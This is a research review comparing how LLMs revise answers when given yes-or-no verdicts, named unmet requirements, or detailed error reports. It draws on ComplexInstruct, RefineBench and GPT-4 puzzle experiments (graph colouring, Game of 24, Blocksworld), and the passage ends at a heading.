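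Writing a short program differs from searching a simulated house in many ways besides the feedback, so this comparison doesn't show that specific feedback prevents wrong diagnoses. Dixit and colleagues therefore reran the 16 frozen ALFWorld tasks with up to ten attempts each. When they erased the memory before every attempt, the agent solved two tasks, both on the first try. Those two had taken seven and eight attempts in the original runs, which suggests that the stored reflections had been hindering the agent.

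They then gave the agent more specific feedback. A program picked out commands that had produced the reply "Nothing happens" and commands the agent had kept repeating, and added them to the prompt for the next reflection. The agent solved three tasks, only one more than with no memory. The share of reflections that mentioned the right object rose from zero to 86%, but the new prompt also restated the task and told the model to name exact objects. The original runs are a poor baseline because the paper counts none of the 16 tasks as solved, yet lists how many attempts each one took to solve.

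A better diagnosis did not make up for a lack of skill. Without help from the program, GPT-4o-mini mentioned the right object in all 142 of its reflections on these tasks, but it also solved only two tasks. In programming, the agent solved two of the four frozen problems both before and after it received details of the failing test.

### Making errors easier to locate

More recent work suggests that models can find many of their own errors if their reasoning is clearly divided into steps. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had models write each step, a single observation, calculation or deduction, as its own paragraph. When the final answer didn't match an answer key, they told the model it was wrong and asked for the number of the first faulty step. They then deleted that step and everything after it, and had the model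 continue from there.

This resembles the experiment by Tyen and colleagues, except that the model has to locate the error itself. Samanta and colleagues tested eight open models on mathematics, science and common sense. The models included three from the Llama 3 family, three from Qwen 2.5 and the two GPT-OSS models, and ranged from 3 to 120 billion parameters. For comparison, the researchers joined the same steps into continuous text and asked the model to quote the passage where the error began.

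Depending on the model, 36% to 90% of attempts with numbered steps left an error-free starting point, compared with 17% to 67% with continuous text. Models were 2.7 times as likely to reach the right answer from an error-free start. The loop with numbered steps raised accuracy by 15 to 31 percentage points and corrected 34% more wrong solutions than the loop with continuous text.

Both loops used the answer key, so the difference between them cannot come from the stopping signal. Some of it may come from the answer format, since a step number is easier to give than an exact quotation, and a misquoted passage counted as a failure. The measure also favors early guesses, because a model that always chose the first step would leave no earlier steps that could contain an error. The larger models did not rely on this, and most of their choices fell on or near the error's true location. Samanta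 and colleagues defined that location by agreement among three Claude models, which were unanimous in 68% of cases.

However, the answer key supplied the verdict, and models struggled when they had to produce it themselves. With a typical review prompt, they flagged only 55% of their wrong first answers. This rose to 59% when they wrote questions about the draft and answered each one without looking at the draft. In later rounds, models also became less able to recognise an answer that was already right.

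In the version without a key, the basic loop corrected 10.8% of initially wrong answers and made 3.9% of initially correct ones wrong. At those rates, it would lower the overall score of any model that was initially right more than about 73% of the time. A version that passed the model's own criticism to later steps worked better for the models that judged their answers most reliably. It nearly doubled the gain for GPT-OSS, while smaller models struggled to use the criticism.

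*Training-Free Inference-Time Self-Reflection and Cost-Bounded Early Stopping* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports gains from a reflection-only loop with no answer key. Accuracy rose by 4.2 percentage points on school arithmetic and by 14.2 points, from 26.2%, on competition mathematics, but showed no clear gain on a mixed set of reasoning puzzles. The loop ended when the model confirmed its own answer, which it did on at least 82% of the competition problems. Only about 40% of the final answers to those problems were right, so at least half of the confirmed answers must have been wrong.

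There is little evidence about current reasoning models. The GPT-OSS models can reason privately before they answer, but Samanta and colleagues turned this off to make all the reasoning visible. Sharma's comparison used the newest models in these experiments, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, but neither had to find the faults in its own work.

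## What did direct comparisons on multi-requirement instructions find?

Zhang and colleagues ran a nearly fair test of whether naming the unmet requirement helps more than a yes-or-no verdict, using instructions with up to six requirements. Their models met all the requirements more often when the feedback named the unmet one, and the advantage was usually larger when there were more requirements. Other tests are smaller or vary more than the feedback. Most of them also favor naming the requirement, but in one, a yes-or-no verdict alone accounted for most of the improvement.

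### Six thousand instructions

Zhang and colleagues built their own set of instructions, ComplexInstruct, because most existing sets had only one or two requirements per instruction. They started from simple requests for a text on some topic and added requirements of 21 types, such as a minimum word count, a forbidden word, a particular language or an answer in JSON. Each type came in eight wordings. They also replaced words such as "paragraph" and "sentence" in the original requests with "text", because those words imply a length that could conflict with an added requirement. The set has 1,000 instructions for each number of requirements from one to six.

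The comparisons covered four open models: Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and a compressed version of Llama-3.1-70B. The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters. Every method had five trials and the same five worked examples for the first draft. The table gives the all-pass rate on instructions with six requirements and uses the paper's label for each method.

| What the model received | Label in the paper | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
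|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, one draft | Vanilla | 6.3% | 20.4% | 25.3% | 35.9% |
| Its own criticism | Reflexion | 5.8% | 20.9% | 25.7% | 36.1% |
| Nothing, best of five drafts (resampling) | Rejection sampling | 6.8% | 31.0% | 36.3% | 50.7% |
| Verdict on the whole instruction | ReAct | 10.7% | 30.7% | 37.2% | 52.1% |
| Named failure | CRITIC | 18.1% | 41.5% | 43.2% | 61.3% |
| Detailed feedback and stored examples | DVR, cold start | 23.6% | 43.8% | 49.2% | 63.1% |

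The labels refer to adaptations, so the table does not rank the original systems. "DVR" stands for Divide-Verify-Refine, and "cold start" means its store of example repairs starts empty and fills as the system works through the instructions.

The all-pass rate was 6.0 to 10.8 percentage points higher when the critic named the failed requirement than when it gave only a yes-or-no verdict. With 1,000 instructions per level, chance alone could produce a difference of about four points when the rates are near 50%, and all four gains are larger than that. The all-pass rate with reflection was within half a point of the rate for a single draft.

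Much of the gain from resampling depended on the checker. In "universal self-consistency", the model wrote several drafts and chose the most consistent one itself, and its choice also scored within half a point of a single draft. When the tools chose the draft, the Llama models scored 10 to 15 points higher than with a single draft. Writing a separate response for each requirement and merging them did slightly worse than a single draft for all four models.

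### The gain from naming at each level

Subtracting the verdict's all-pass rate from the named failure's gives the gain from naming, in percentage points:

| Requirements | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 9.6 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 6.8 | 3.7 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 9.9 | 12.0 | 2.2 | 8.7 |
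| 6 | 7.4 | 10.8 | 6.0 | 9.2 |

The first row serves as a check on the experiment. When an instruction has only one requirement, a verdict already identifies what failed, so naming it should add nothing. Naming it added almost nothing for the Llama models and 2.9 points for Mistral-7B, which is about as much as chance could produce.

The gain from naming the unmet requirement rises with each added requirement only for Llama-3.1-70B. Mistral-7B's gain peaks at four requirements because it seldom completes a longer list, whatever feedback it gets. Relative to its all-pass rate with a yes-or-no verdict, though, its gain keeps growing, from about a third at four requirements to more than two-thirds at six. Llama-3.1-8B gained the least at most levels, and its dip at five requirements could be due to chance.

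The gain from naming the failure also differed between sets of instructions with the same number of requirements. Zhang and colleagues also used CoDI, a set of 500 instructions that each ask for a specific topic and sentiment. On CoDI, naming the failure added 8.2 points for Mistral-7B, 12.0 for Llama-3-8B and 9.4 for Llama-3.1-8B. On the ComplexInstruct instructions with two requirements, the same models gained 4.7, 4.5 and 1.0 points. Models may find it harder to identify a mismatch in topic or sentiment without help than a missing title or keyword, but Zhang and colleagues did not test why the gains differed.

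On IFEval, a benchmark of checkable instructions (Zhou et al., 2023), naming the failed requirement raised the all-pass rate by only 1.6 points over a yes-or-no verdict for Mistral-7B, the one model tested. The rate was 54.0% with a verdict, 55.5% with a named failure and 60.4% with the full system.

### Does a verdict beat trying again?

For the Llama models, a yes-or-no verdict hardly improved on resampling. At six requirements, its all-pass rate was between 0.3 points below and 1.4 points above that of resampling. Showing a model its failed draft and telling it that something was wrong therefore helped little more than a fresh attempt. Most of the verdict's benefit for these models came from using the checker to identify good answers.

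Mistral-7B did better with a verdict at every level, by 3.9 points at six requirements and 9.5 at two. However, resampling helped this model oddly little, raising the all-pass rate at six requirements from 6.3% to 6.8%. If the drafts were independent, at least one in five would pass about 28% of the time. The model was probably repeating its mistakes. Only 24% of its first drafts followed a ban on commas, compared with 91% for Llama-3-8B, and new drafts from a model that nearly always uses commas will mostly fail in the same way.

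On the other two benchmarks, resampling worked normally for Mistral-7B, and using a verdict was only slightly better: 80.4% versus 79.8% on CoDI, and 54.0% versus 53.2% on IFEval. So the case for a verdict over resampling depends on one model and one set of instructions.

### Separating the details from the stored examples

On instructions with six requirements, the full system scored 1.8 to 6.0 points higher than the loop that named the failed requirement. But its messages were also more detailed, and it showed the model up to eight repairs of the same type, while the other loops used five fixed examples.

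Zhang and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the detailed feedback and the store of examples by removing one or both for the three smaller models. They chart the gains over a single draft without giving exact numbers, and conclude that both parts are needed. The version without the store gained much less than the full system. They attribute this to the variety of repairs, because one fixed set of examples cannot show how to shorten a text, add a keyword and remove commas.

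Filling the store in advance mattered less. In the "warm start" version, the system first worked through 6,000 other instructions to collect examples. On instructions with six requirements, this added 3.1 points to Llama-3-8B's rate and 1.1 to Llama-3.1-70B's, and changed the other two models' rates by less than half a point. The cold-start store also filled up during the test, so these results don't show that the examples are unimportant.

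For Llama-3.1-70B, the largest of the four models, details and stored examples together added only 1.8 points at six requirements, after naming the unmet requirement had added 9.2. The two gains were closer for Mistral-7B (5.5 and 7.4 points) and equal for Llama-3.1-8B (6.0 each). The largest model may be better at working out the repair once it knows which requirement it missed, but this is a guess because the experiment included only one model of that size.

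The full system's gains over a single draft varied by type of requirement, and some of the largest were on the comma ban and length. Mistral-7B's success with the comma ban rose from 24% to 73% with the full system, in which the tool's message gives the position of each comma. Llama-3.1-8B met 68.6% of length requirements in its first drafts and 83.6% with the full system, though length was still its hardest category. These figures combine the effects of selection, naming, detail and examples.

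### Did every loop get the same number of attempts?

Divide-Verify-Refine resets its count of five trials after each successful repair. If the named-failure loop did the same and the verdict loop did not, part of the apparent gain from naming the failure would come from extra attempts. Zhang and colleagues state that every method had five trials and describe the named-failure version as a variant of Divide-Verify-Refine, but they do not specify whether its count also reset.

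The running times suggest that any difference was small. The verdict loop took 36.5 seconds per instruction, and the named-failure loop took 38.0, about 4% longer. The full system was faster than both. But these times are for Mistral-7B, which repaired drafts least often and so would have triggered the fewest resets. The Llama models could have used more extra attempts, and the paper gives no times for them.

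Equal counting would not remove another difference. If a program receives a result for each requirement, it can keep a revision that fixes one of three faults and build on it. If it receives only a verdict on the whole instruction, it cannot distinguish that revision from one that fixed nothing. Naming the failure can therefore help the program save partial progress as well as help the model find the fault.

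### Giving the verdict more rounds

Su and colleagues ran a small test in which the yes-or-no verdict got more rounds of revision than the detailed feedback. They first tried NSVIF, their logic-based checker, in a simple travel-planning agent. GPT-4.1 had to write a travel plan that met three requirements, and its plan broke the dietary one. After NSVIF reported the violation, the model corrected the dish in one revision.

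One test used nine writing instructions that GPT-4.1 had failed to follow, each with two to ten requirements. When the model received NSVIF's report, it repaired all nine answers in fewer than five rounds. With only a verdict and up to 15 rounds, it repaired six, one of which took 11 rounds. Its repeated attempts at the other three never passed.

| Feedback to GPT-4.1 | Fixed in under 3 rounds | Fixed later | Never fixed |
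|---|---|---|---|
| NSVIF's report | 5 | 4, all in under 5 rounds | 0 |
| Verdict only | 5 | 1, after 11 rounds | 3 |

Too few attempts cannot explain the verdict's failures here. But for more than half of the instructions, the model needed fewer than three rounds with either message. The report's advantage comes from four instructions, and a paired test on four cases that all favour the same message gives p = 0.125. The report also contained more than the name of the requirement, and the extra information probably helped with word counts. Su and colleagues list word counts and tone as the requirements that took the model several rounds. NSVIF also determined when an answer had passed, so any errors it made would affect the results.

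### A generic request to answer again

Yuan tested a message with even less information on 329 Chinese prompts, each with about two checkable requirements. When the checker found a failure, the model received one generic request to answer again and meet all the requirements. Yuan's full system instead listed the failed requirements with their target values and asked for one rewrite. Both versions had the same number of attempts. The models always output their most likely next word, so repeating the original prompt would only have reproduced the original answer.

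| Model | Message | Prompts that newly passed | Prompts that newly failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Generic request | 12 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Full system | 57 | 3 |
| 7B reasoning model | Generic request | 16 | 10 |
| 7B reasoning model | Full system | 53 | 6 |

Neither gain from the generic request was statistically significant (p = 0.83 and p = 0.33), while the full system was significantly better than the generic request for both models. The generic request could turn a pass into a failure, probably because the original checker had sent back some good answers by mistake. Yuan later corrected the checker's errors.

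The full system also controlled length while the model was writing. It kept count for the model and could end the answer, so Yuan does not credit the improvement to naming alone. The length control clearly mattered, because after Yuan corrected its counting and reran the system, the net gain rose from 54 prompts to 75 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 47 to 68 for the reasoning model.

In another version, the system added to the prompt a list of the requirements it had found, before the model wrote anything. Without any revision, this raised the number of passing answers from 209 to 225 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 170 to 188 for the reasoning model. The list helped more than the generic retry, even though it contained no information about any failure. Some of the benefit of naming a failed requirement may therefore come from repeating the requirement to the model.

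### Two tests on more technical tasks

The strongest result in favour of a bare verdict comes from *GraphInstruct* (Wei, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), which had models produce graphs (networks of points joined by lines) that satisfied written requirements, such as a given number of points or a tree structure. One experiment gave GPT-4o-mini three rounds and varied the message from a plain retry, through a verdict and the category that failed, to the expected and observed values for each requirement. The verdict alone produced 75% of the gain.

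The remaining quarter of the gain came from feedback more specific than "failed". The verdict may look stronger here than it would in Zhang and colleagues' experiment because the benchmark's quality score, unlike the all-pass rate, gives partial credit.

Wei and colleagues also found that when instructions asked for graphs typical of a field, such as chemistry or social networks, scores did not improve under any of the 24 combinations of feedback and number of rounds. They conclude that the model lacked knowledge of the field, so it needed reference material rather than more revision.

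Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement*, had a model turn a description of a program into a formal specification, a precise logical statement of which inputs the program accepts and which outputs are correct. Their system splits the description into requirements and writes tests for each one. For "find the most frequent element", the requirements include a rule for ties. If the specification accepts a wrong answer for the list [1, 2], where both numbers appear once, the system traces the failed test to that rule and asks the model to repair the clause.

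The comparison version used tests but did not split the description or connect a failed test to a requirement. Both versions allowed 25 revisions.

| Method | Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | 59.0% | 29.3% |
| Test results without requirements | 73.8% | 20.9% |
| Requirements identified, no adversarial tests | 81.0% | 48.9% |
| Full system | 86.6% | 50.3% |

Adversarial tests are written to break a specification that has passed all the other tests. Without them, the version that identified requirements was still 7.2 points ahead of plain test results for Claude Opus 4.5 and 28.0 points ahead for Qwen3-Coder-30B. Qwen3-Coder-30B did worse with plain test results than with no revision, even though a failed test contains more information than a yes-or-no verdict. It seems the model couldn't work out from each failed test which part of the specification might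 be wrong.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of naming the unmet requirement, because the model also wrote its first specification from the list of requirements, and that list may have improved the draft before any test failed. Ye and colleagues consider splitting the description the most important component.

### Larger and newer models

The open models in Zhang and colleagues' experiment date from 2024, and stronger models fail less often on the first draft. GPT-4-turbo met all six requirements in 42.6% of single drafts without worked examples. Llama-3.1-8B met them 6.3% of the time without tools, worked examples or repeated attempts, and 49.6% of the time when the warm-start version of Divide-Verify-Refine provided all three.

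*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared how well 34 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, revised their answers with and without being told what they had missed. Its 1,000 problems come from 11 fields, including mathematics, law and the humanities, and each has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions. GPT-4.1 graded every answer against its checklist. In one setting, the model revised its answer up to four times without feedback and decided when to stop. In the other, it was told which checklist items its last answer had missed.

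Without feedback, no model improved by more than 2.6 points. When told which requirements they had missed, Claude Opus 4.1 rose from 18.7% to 98.4% and GPT-5 from 27.5% to 79.0%. Llama-3.1-8B, at the low end, rose from 1.4% to 30.1%.

These gains are much larger than the ones on ComplexInstruct, partly because the checklist contains new information. ComplexInstruct includes every requirement in the instruction, whereas RefineBench leaves the checklist out of the problem. For most RefineBench problems, models drafted the checklist from a reference answer and the researchers revised it by hand. From a missed item, the model being tested can therefore learn what a good answer should contain as well as where its own answer fell short.

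Lee and colleagues provide a way to estimate this effect. They gave two models the full checklist without marking which items the answer had missed:

| Model | Information for revision | First answer | After one revision | After four revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | None | 4.7% | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Full checklist | 4.7% | 45.0% | 48.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Missed items | 4.7% | 43.2% | 69.7% |
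| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 29.5% | 30.7% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Full checklist | 29.5% | 70.7% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Missed items | 29.5% | 76.4% | 94.7% |

After four revisions, the full checklist accounts for about two-thirds of the difference between no feedback and named failures. Naming the missed items adds another 21.5 points for Llama-3.1-70B and 18.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of this gain appears only after the first revision, and Llama-3.1-70B did slightly better at first with the full checklist. In later rounds, a model given only the checklist has to find its remaining mistakes itself, while a model given named failures gets a new report on each draft.

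That remaining gap is RefineBench's closest measure of the value of naming a failure, but it also includes the value of knowing when to stop, because feedback that lists no more missed items shows that the response is finished. None of the settings gave the model only a verdict.

In a further test, Lee and colleagues limited the possible feedback to half of the checklist. The models fixed the faults covered by that half but made much less progress on the others. We should therefore not expect a critic that can check only some of the requirements to prompt a general improvement in the rest.

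In other benchmarks, newer models improved after being told which requirements they had missed, but the results don't show how much of the improvement came from naming those requirements. *Ask, Fail, Repeat* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) listed the unmet requirements after each of a model's first two answers to a Chinese instruction. The all-pass rate of o3-mini, OpenAI's small reasoning model, rose from 58.3% on the first answer to 78.1% on the third. GPT-4o-mini's rose from 26.5% to 39.5%.

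Their results also suggest that an outside list of failures can replace some of a model's own checking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet met every requirement in 48.2% of first answers when it reasoned at length beforehand and in 35.9% when it did not. By the third answer, the rates were 69.7% and 66.1%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the gap narrowed because the feedback and earlier drafts serve as reasoning for a model that has done none of its own.

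For coding agents, *OctoBench* (2026) reports a smaller gain for a stronger model. Feeding failed checks back as explicit requirements raised the all-pass rate by 7.2 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and by 16.8 points (from 21.4%) for ChatGLM-4.6. Both *OctoBench* and Wang and colleagues' benchmark compare later attempts with the first, so some of the gains may come from simply trying again.

The newest models can revise short texts almost perfectly when given detailed feedback. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, gave 19 models an accurate report of every violation and allowed up to eight revisions. The tasks set exact word counts, required certain words in certain positions, or combined a required number of sentences with other limits. Averaged over the three kinds of task, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 99.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%. The weakest model,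 Qwen3 1.7B, succeeded in 17.4%. The main experiment did not test a yes-or-no verdict alone, so the two leading models might have done nearly as well with less information.

Other small models might gain less from named failures than the four that Zhang and colleagues tested. Three of those four belong to the Llama family, and Llama 3.1 8B is unusually good at acting on feedback for its size. It succeeded in 75.8% of cases, compared with an average of 39.3% for the 12 models that Jiang and colleagues ran on their own machines. On the word-count tasks, it beat three other small models by 42.5 to 77.1 points, even when both models in a comparison started from the same drafts. However, Mistral-7B also gained from named failures.

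Researchers would need harder instructions than these to compare yes-or-no verdicts with named failures on the strongest current models. *ComplexIF* (2026) may be suitable. Its tasks combine several requirements with several turns of conversation, and the models it tested, including frontier ones, met only 37.5% of individual requirements on average.

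## Why did a yes-or-no verdict do as well in some puzzles?

The strongest evidence against detailed feedback comes from experiments on GPT-4 at Arizona State University in 2023 and 2024, when GPT-4 was the leading model. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) gave GPT-4 four kinds of puzzle and compared a yes-or-no verdict with messages that identified the errors. On three of the four, the verdict did about as well as the detailed messages, and so did asking for fifteen fresh answers. They concluded that what the feedback says matters much less than earlier work had claimed, and that most of the gain comes from having enough guesses and a reliable checker.

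### Four puzzles with exact checkers

All four puzzles have a sound checker, a program that never accepts a wrong answer and never rejects a right one.

- In graph colouring, the model gives each point (vertex) in a network a colour so that no two points joined by a line (edge) share one. The graphs had 10 to 17 vertices and about 24 edges on average, and the prompt gave the number of colours allowed. The checker compares the colours at the two ends of every edge.
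- In the Game of 24, the model combines four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. The checker evaluates the expression.
- In Blocksworld, the model plans a series of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks. It can move only one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. The checker, a standard program called VAL, follows the plan move by move.
- Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with the vocabulary replaced by unrelated words. A move might be "succumb object a", which requires a condition called "pain".

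GPT-4 attempted 100 puzzles of each kind, with up to 15 rounds of feedback. In every round it saw all its earlier answers and the feedback on them. With a yes-or-no verdict, it learned only that the answer was wrong. Depending on the puzzle, a "first error" message gave one edge whose ends shared a colour, the value of the expression, or the first illegal move and the condition it broke. An "all errors" message listed every fault. The Game of 24 had no "all errors" message because there was only one result to report.

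| Method | Graph colouring | Game of 24 | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 16% | 5% | 40% | 4% |
| Self-criticism | 2% | 3% | 55% | 0% |
| Verdict | 38% | 36% | 60% | 10% |
| First error | 37% | 38% | 87% | 8% |
| All errors | 34% | – | 83% | 6% |
| 15 independent samples | 40% | 28% | 68% | 9% |
| 25 independent samples | 44% | 42% | 72% | 14% |

The last two rows show resampling with the sound checker. Without the checker, taking the most common of 15 answers scored within two points of a single attempt on every puzzle. As with the Llama models in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, most of the gain that seemed to come from the verdict came from selecting among answers.

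Resampling also uses less input. A feedback loop sends the whole history back to the model each round, so its total input grows with roughly the square of the number of rounds. The 25 samples beat every form of feedback on three of the four puzzles. With 150 samples, GPT-4 solved 70% of the Game of 24 puzzles.

### What 100 puzzles can show

Blocksworld does not fit the general conclusion. The size of the exception is clear from the standard error of the difference between two success rates, p₁ and p₂, each measured on n puzzles:

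$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

In graph colouring, scores for the different kinds of feedback differed by at most four points, the gap between a verdict and a full list of errors. The standard error is 6.8 points, so the gap is only 0.6 standard errors and could easily be chance. In Blocksworld, identifying the first error scored 27 points higher than a verdict, a gap of 4.5 standard errors, and 15 points higher than 25 independent samples. The conclusion that the content of feedback matters little therefore holds for three of the four puzzles.

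Even there, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. In graph colouring, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of identifying the first error runs from a loss of 14 points to a gain of 12. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, naming a failure produced gains of 6 to 11 points on instructions with six requirements, which fall within that range. GPT-4 tried the same puzzles under each kind of feedback, so comparing the results puzzle by puzzle would be more precise, but the paper gives only totals.

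An earlier Blocksworld experiment had a result in the same direction as the later one. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) tested GPT-4 on 50 puzzles at each level of feedback. It solved 74% with a yes-or-no verdict and 86% when given either the first error or all errors. The researchers interpreted this effect as minimal. The gap is about 1.5 standard errors, which is too small to establish whether naming errors helped. The 2023 and 2024 papers report identical Blocksworld scores for single attempts and for self-criticism, so they probably share some data and should not count as two independent tests.

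### When GPT-4 checked its own answers

Self-criticism lowered GPT-4's score on graph colouring from 16% to 2%, mainly because GPT-4 rejected correct answers. In a separate test of its checking, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings. A loop with such a checker rejects correct drafts and keeps revising until it reaches the round limit.

*GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) traced this in an earlier version of the experiment. GPT-4 produced a correct colouring for 40 of the 100 graphs at some point in the loop, but did not recognise any of these colourings as correct. In 39 cases it reported conflicts that did not exist. The other colouring was kept only because it came in the last round.

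Those 40 graphs also provide the best evidence for the view that the content of the feedback matters little. If a sound checker had stopped each run at the first correct colouring while GPT-4 still wrote the messages, the score would have been 40%. Accurate messages from the checker produced about the same score. Many of GPT-4's criticisms were false, but with the checker deciding when to stop, they appear not to have lowered the score overall.

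False criticism could still harm an individual run. In one run printed in the paper, GPT-4's first colouring of a 14-vertex graph had three conflicts. GPT-4 found one of them, between vertices 9 and 11, and invented another between vertices 0 and 3, which are not connected. Its next draft fixed all three real conflicts but also changed the colour of vertex 3, which then clashed with vertex 11. If vertex 3 had kept its old colour, the second attempt would have solved the puzzle. GPT-4 then reported three more imaginary conflicts, missed the real one, and never solved the puzzle.

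In Blocksworld, GPT-4 made the opposite mistake. It accepted 38 of the 45 wrong final plans in Valmeekam and colleagues' experiment and rejected only 1 of the 55 right ones. Self-criticism still raised the score from 40% to 55%, though some of that gain may have come from the extra attempts. GPT-4 was much worse at identifying what was wrong with a plan than at detecting that something was wrong. In the 2024 study, it rejected 25 of 40 illegal plans it had written, but did not correctly identify both the faulty move and the broken condition in any of them.

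Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step before giving its verdict raised its accuracy as a checker for the Game of 24 from 87% to 99%, and raised the self-criticism loop's score from 3% to 32%. On graph colouring, the same change left the loop with a score of zero.

### Local and global repairs

One explanation for the difference between puzzles is that some errors can be fixed without changing the rest of the answer, while others require changes across the whole answer. The 14-vertex graph shows why a message about one edge can be of little use. Vertices 9 and 11 are connected and both have colour 3. Each also has neighbours in colours 1 and 2, so giving either vertex a new colour creates a new conflict. One repair is to change vertex 11 to colour 2 and then change vertex 5, a neighbour of vertex 11 that already had colour 2. A message about vertices 9 and 11 doesn't indicate that vertex 5 has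 to change.

Repairs in Blocksworld are often simpler. Suppose a plan tries to pick up the red block while the yellow block is on top of it. VAL reports the illegal move and the condition it broke (the red block must be clear), while a bare verdict gives neither. The condition suggests taking off the yellow block and putting it down first. VAL also checks moves in order, so every move before the reported one is legal and the model can keep that part of the plan.

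The Game of 24 is more like graph colouring in this respect. If an expression comes to 15, the result shows how far it is from 24 but not which operation to change. In one printed example, with the numbers 1, 1, 4 and 6, GPT-4 submitted expressions equal to 15, 18 and 17 in successive rounds. It needed seven messages in all, although 4 × 6 × 1 × 1 is a solution.

Some evidence from the 2023 colouring study supports this explanation. Stechly and colleagues recorded whether GPT-4 gave different colours to the two vertices named in the message. When the message gave one conflict, GPT-4 did so in 94% of cases, compared with about two-thirds expected from random colouring with three colours. GPT-4 therefore usually made the local repair, but its overall score was no better than with a yes-or-no verdict. This would be expected if local repairs often create conflicts elsewhere. But the study did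 not count new conflicts, and nobody has varied how local the repairs are while keeping the puzzle otherwise the same.

The same measurement makes it unlikely that GPT-4 ignored the messages. Some models resist correct feedback, but GPT-4 seems to have followed feedback too readily here. When the researchers falsely reported a conflict on a correctly coloured edge, they again counted 94% of the reported edges as fixed. This second figure is harder to interpret because the ends of those edges already had different colours. There is no similar measurement for the Game of 24 or Mystery Blocksworld. In the printed Game of 24 example, though, GPT-4 was told that it had left out a number, and its next expression used all four.

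### The same puzzle in strange words

Results on Mystery Blocksworld show that a local repair is not enough. It has the same moves, rules and goals as Blocksworld under different names, and VAL checks both in the same way. Yet when the message gave the first error, GPT-4 solved 87% of the Blocksworld puzzles and 8% of the renamed ones.

The strange vocabulary may have hidden the meaning of the feedback. A model told that the red block is not clear can guess that it should take something off it, but a model told that "pain" is not true for an object must have worked out the rules to know what to do. But the renaming also made the puzzle itself much harder. GPT-4's success rate on a single attempt fell from 40% to 4%, and when it checked plans it rejected 100 of 103 correct ones. It probably had trouble with the rules before it received any feedback. Describing the puzzle in strange words and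 the errors in plain ones would help separate the two problems, but the study did not include this test.

### Planning systems with several critics

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) built the Arizona State group's findings into a general design for planning systems. In their design, a model generates plans and a set of outside critics tests them. If the critics are sound, the system never outputs a plan that breaks a requirement they cover. Whether it finds a valid plan depends on the range of plans the model can generate.

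*Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (Gundawar, Verma and colleagues, 2024) applied the design to TravelPlanner, a benchmark of travel requests such as a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach on a budget of $1,400. A format critic runs first, because the other critics can only process a correctly formatted plan. Separate critics then check requirements such as the budget, the room type and whether the restaurants exist in the database. The system combines all the problems they find into one message and allows up to ten rounds. On 180 requests, this raised GPT-4-Turbo's success rate from 4.4% to 20.6%.

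They also tried using only some of the critics with GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model that solved none of the requests on its own. It solved 5.0% with all the critics, 2.8% with only those for common sense, 1.6% with only those for the stated requirements, and 1.1% with only the format critic. But removing a critic also changes when the system stops, because it then accepts plans that the critic would have rejected, so the experiment cannot separate this effect from that of losing the critic's messages.

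In *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, a later paper from the same group, Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) varied only the message. They had GPT-4o-mini find a meeting time that suited everyone's calendar. A verdict asking for an alternative time did consistently worse than full feedback, while reporting only the first problem did about as well as reporting them all. They chart these results without giving exact numbers. The pattern resembles Blocksworld more than graph colouring, so it is hard to treat the colouring result as the general rule for planning.

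The critics' messages seem to have helped mainly with the latest draft. Showing GPT-4o-mini more of its earlier failed schedules improved its accuracy, though going beyond about ten added little. Including the old criticisms with those schedules made no significant difference.

On the travel task, GPT-4o gained more when a program acted on the criticism. If a critic rejected a hotel, for example because of its minimum stay, the program deleted that hotel from the information in later prompts. This raised GPT-4o's success rate from 21.1% to 36.1%, but GPT-4o-mini's hardly improved, from 12.2% to 12.7%. GPT-4o could presumably have avoided the rejected hotels itself, but by default each message covered only the latest draft, so it could return to an option a critic had already ruled out.

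Lee, Fischer and colleagues (2025) compared revision with resampling on the same benchmark in *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking*, using many more attempts. Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 55.6% of the requests with up to 800 independent drafts. It solved about 83% when it wrote ten drafts and revised each one for 80 turns, with written feedback from a program. A method that also combined the best drafts reached 95.6%. Travel plans have many separate parts, so a model can often replace one hotel or restaurant and keep the rest. However, in the revision method the model also had to analyse each draft before rewriting it, so the program's messages alone do not explain the 27-point gap.

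### Reasoning models

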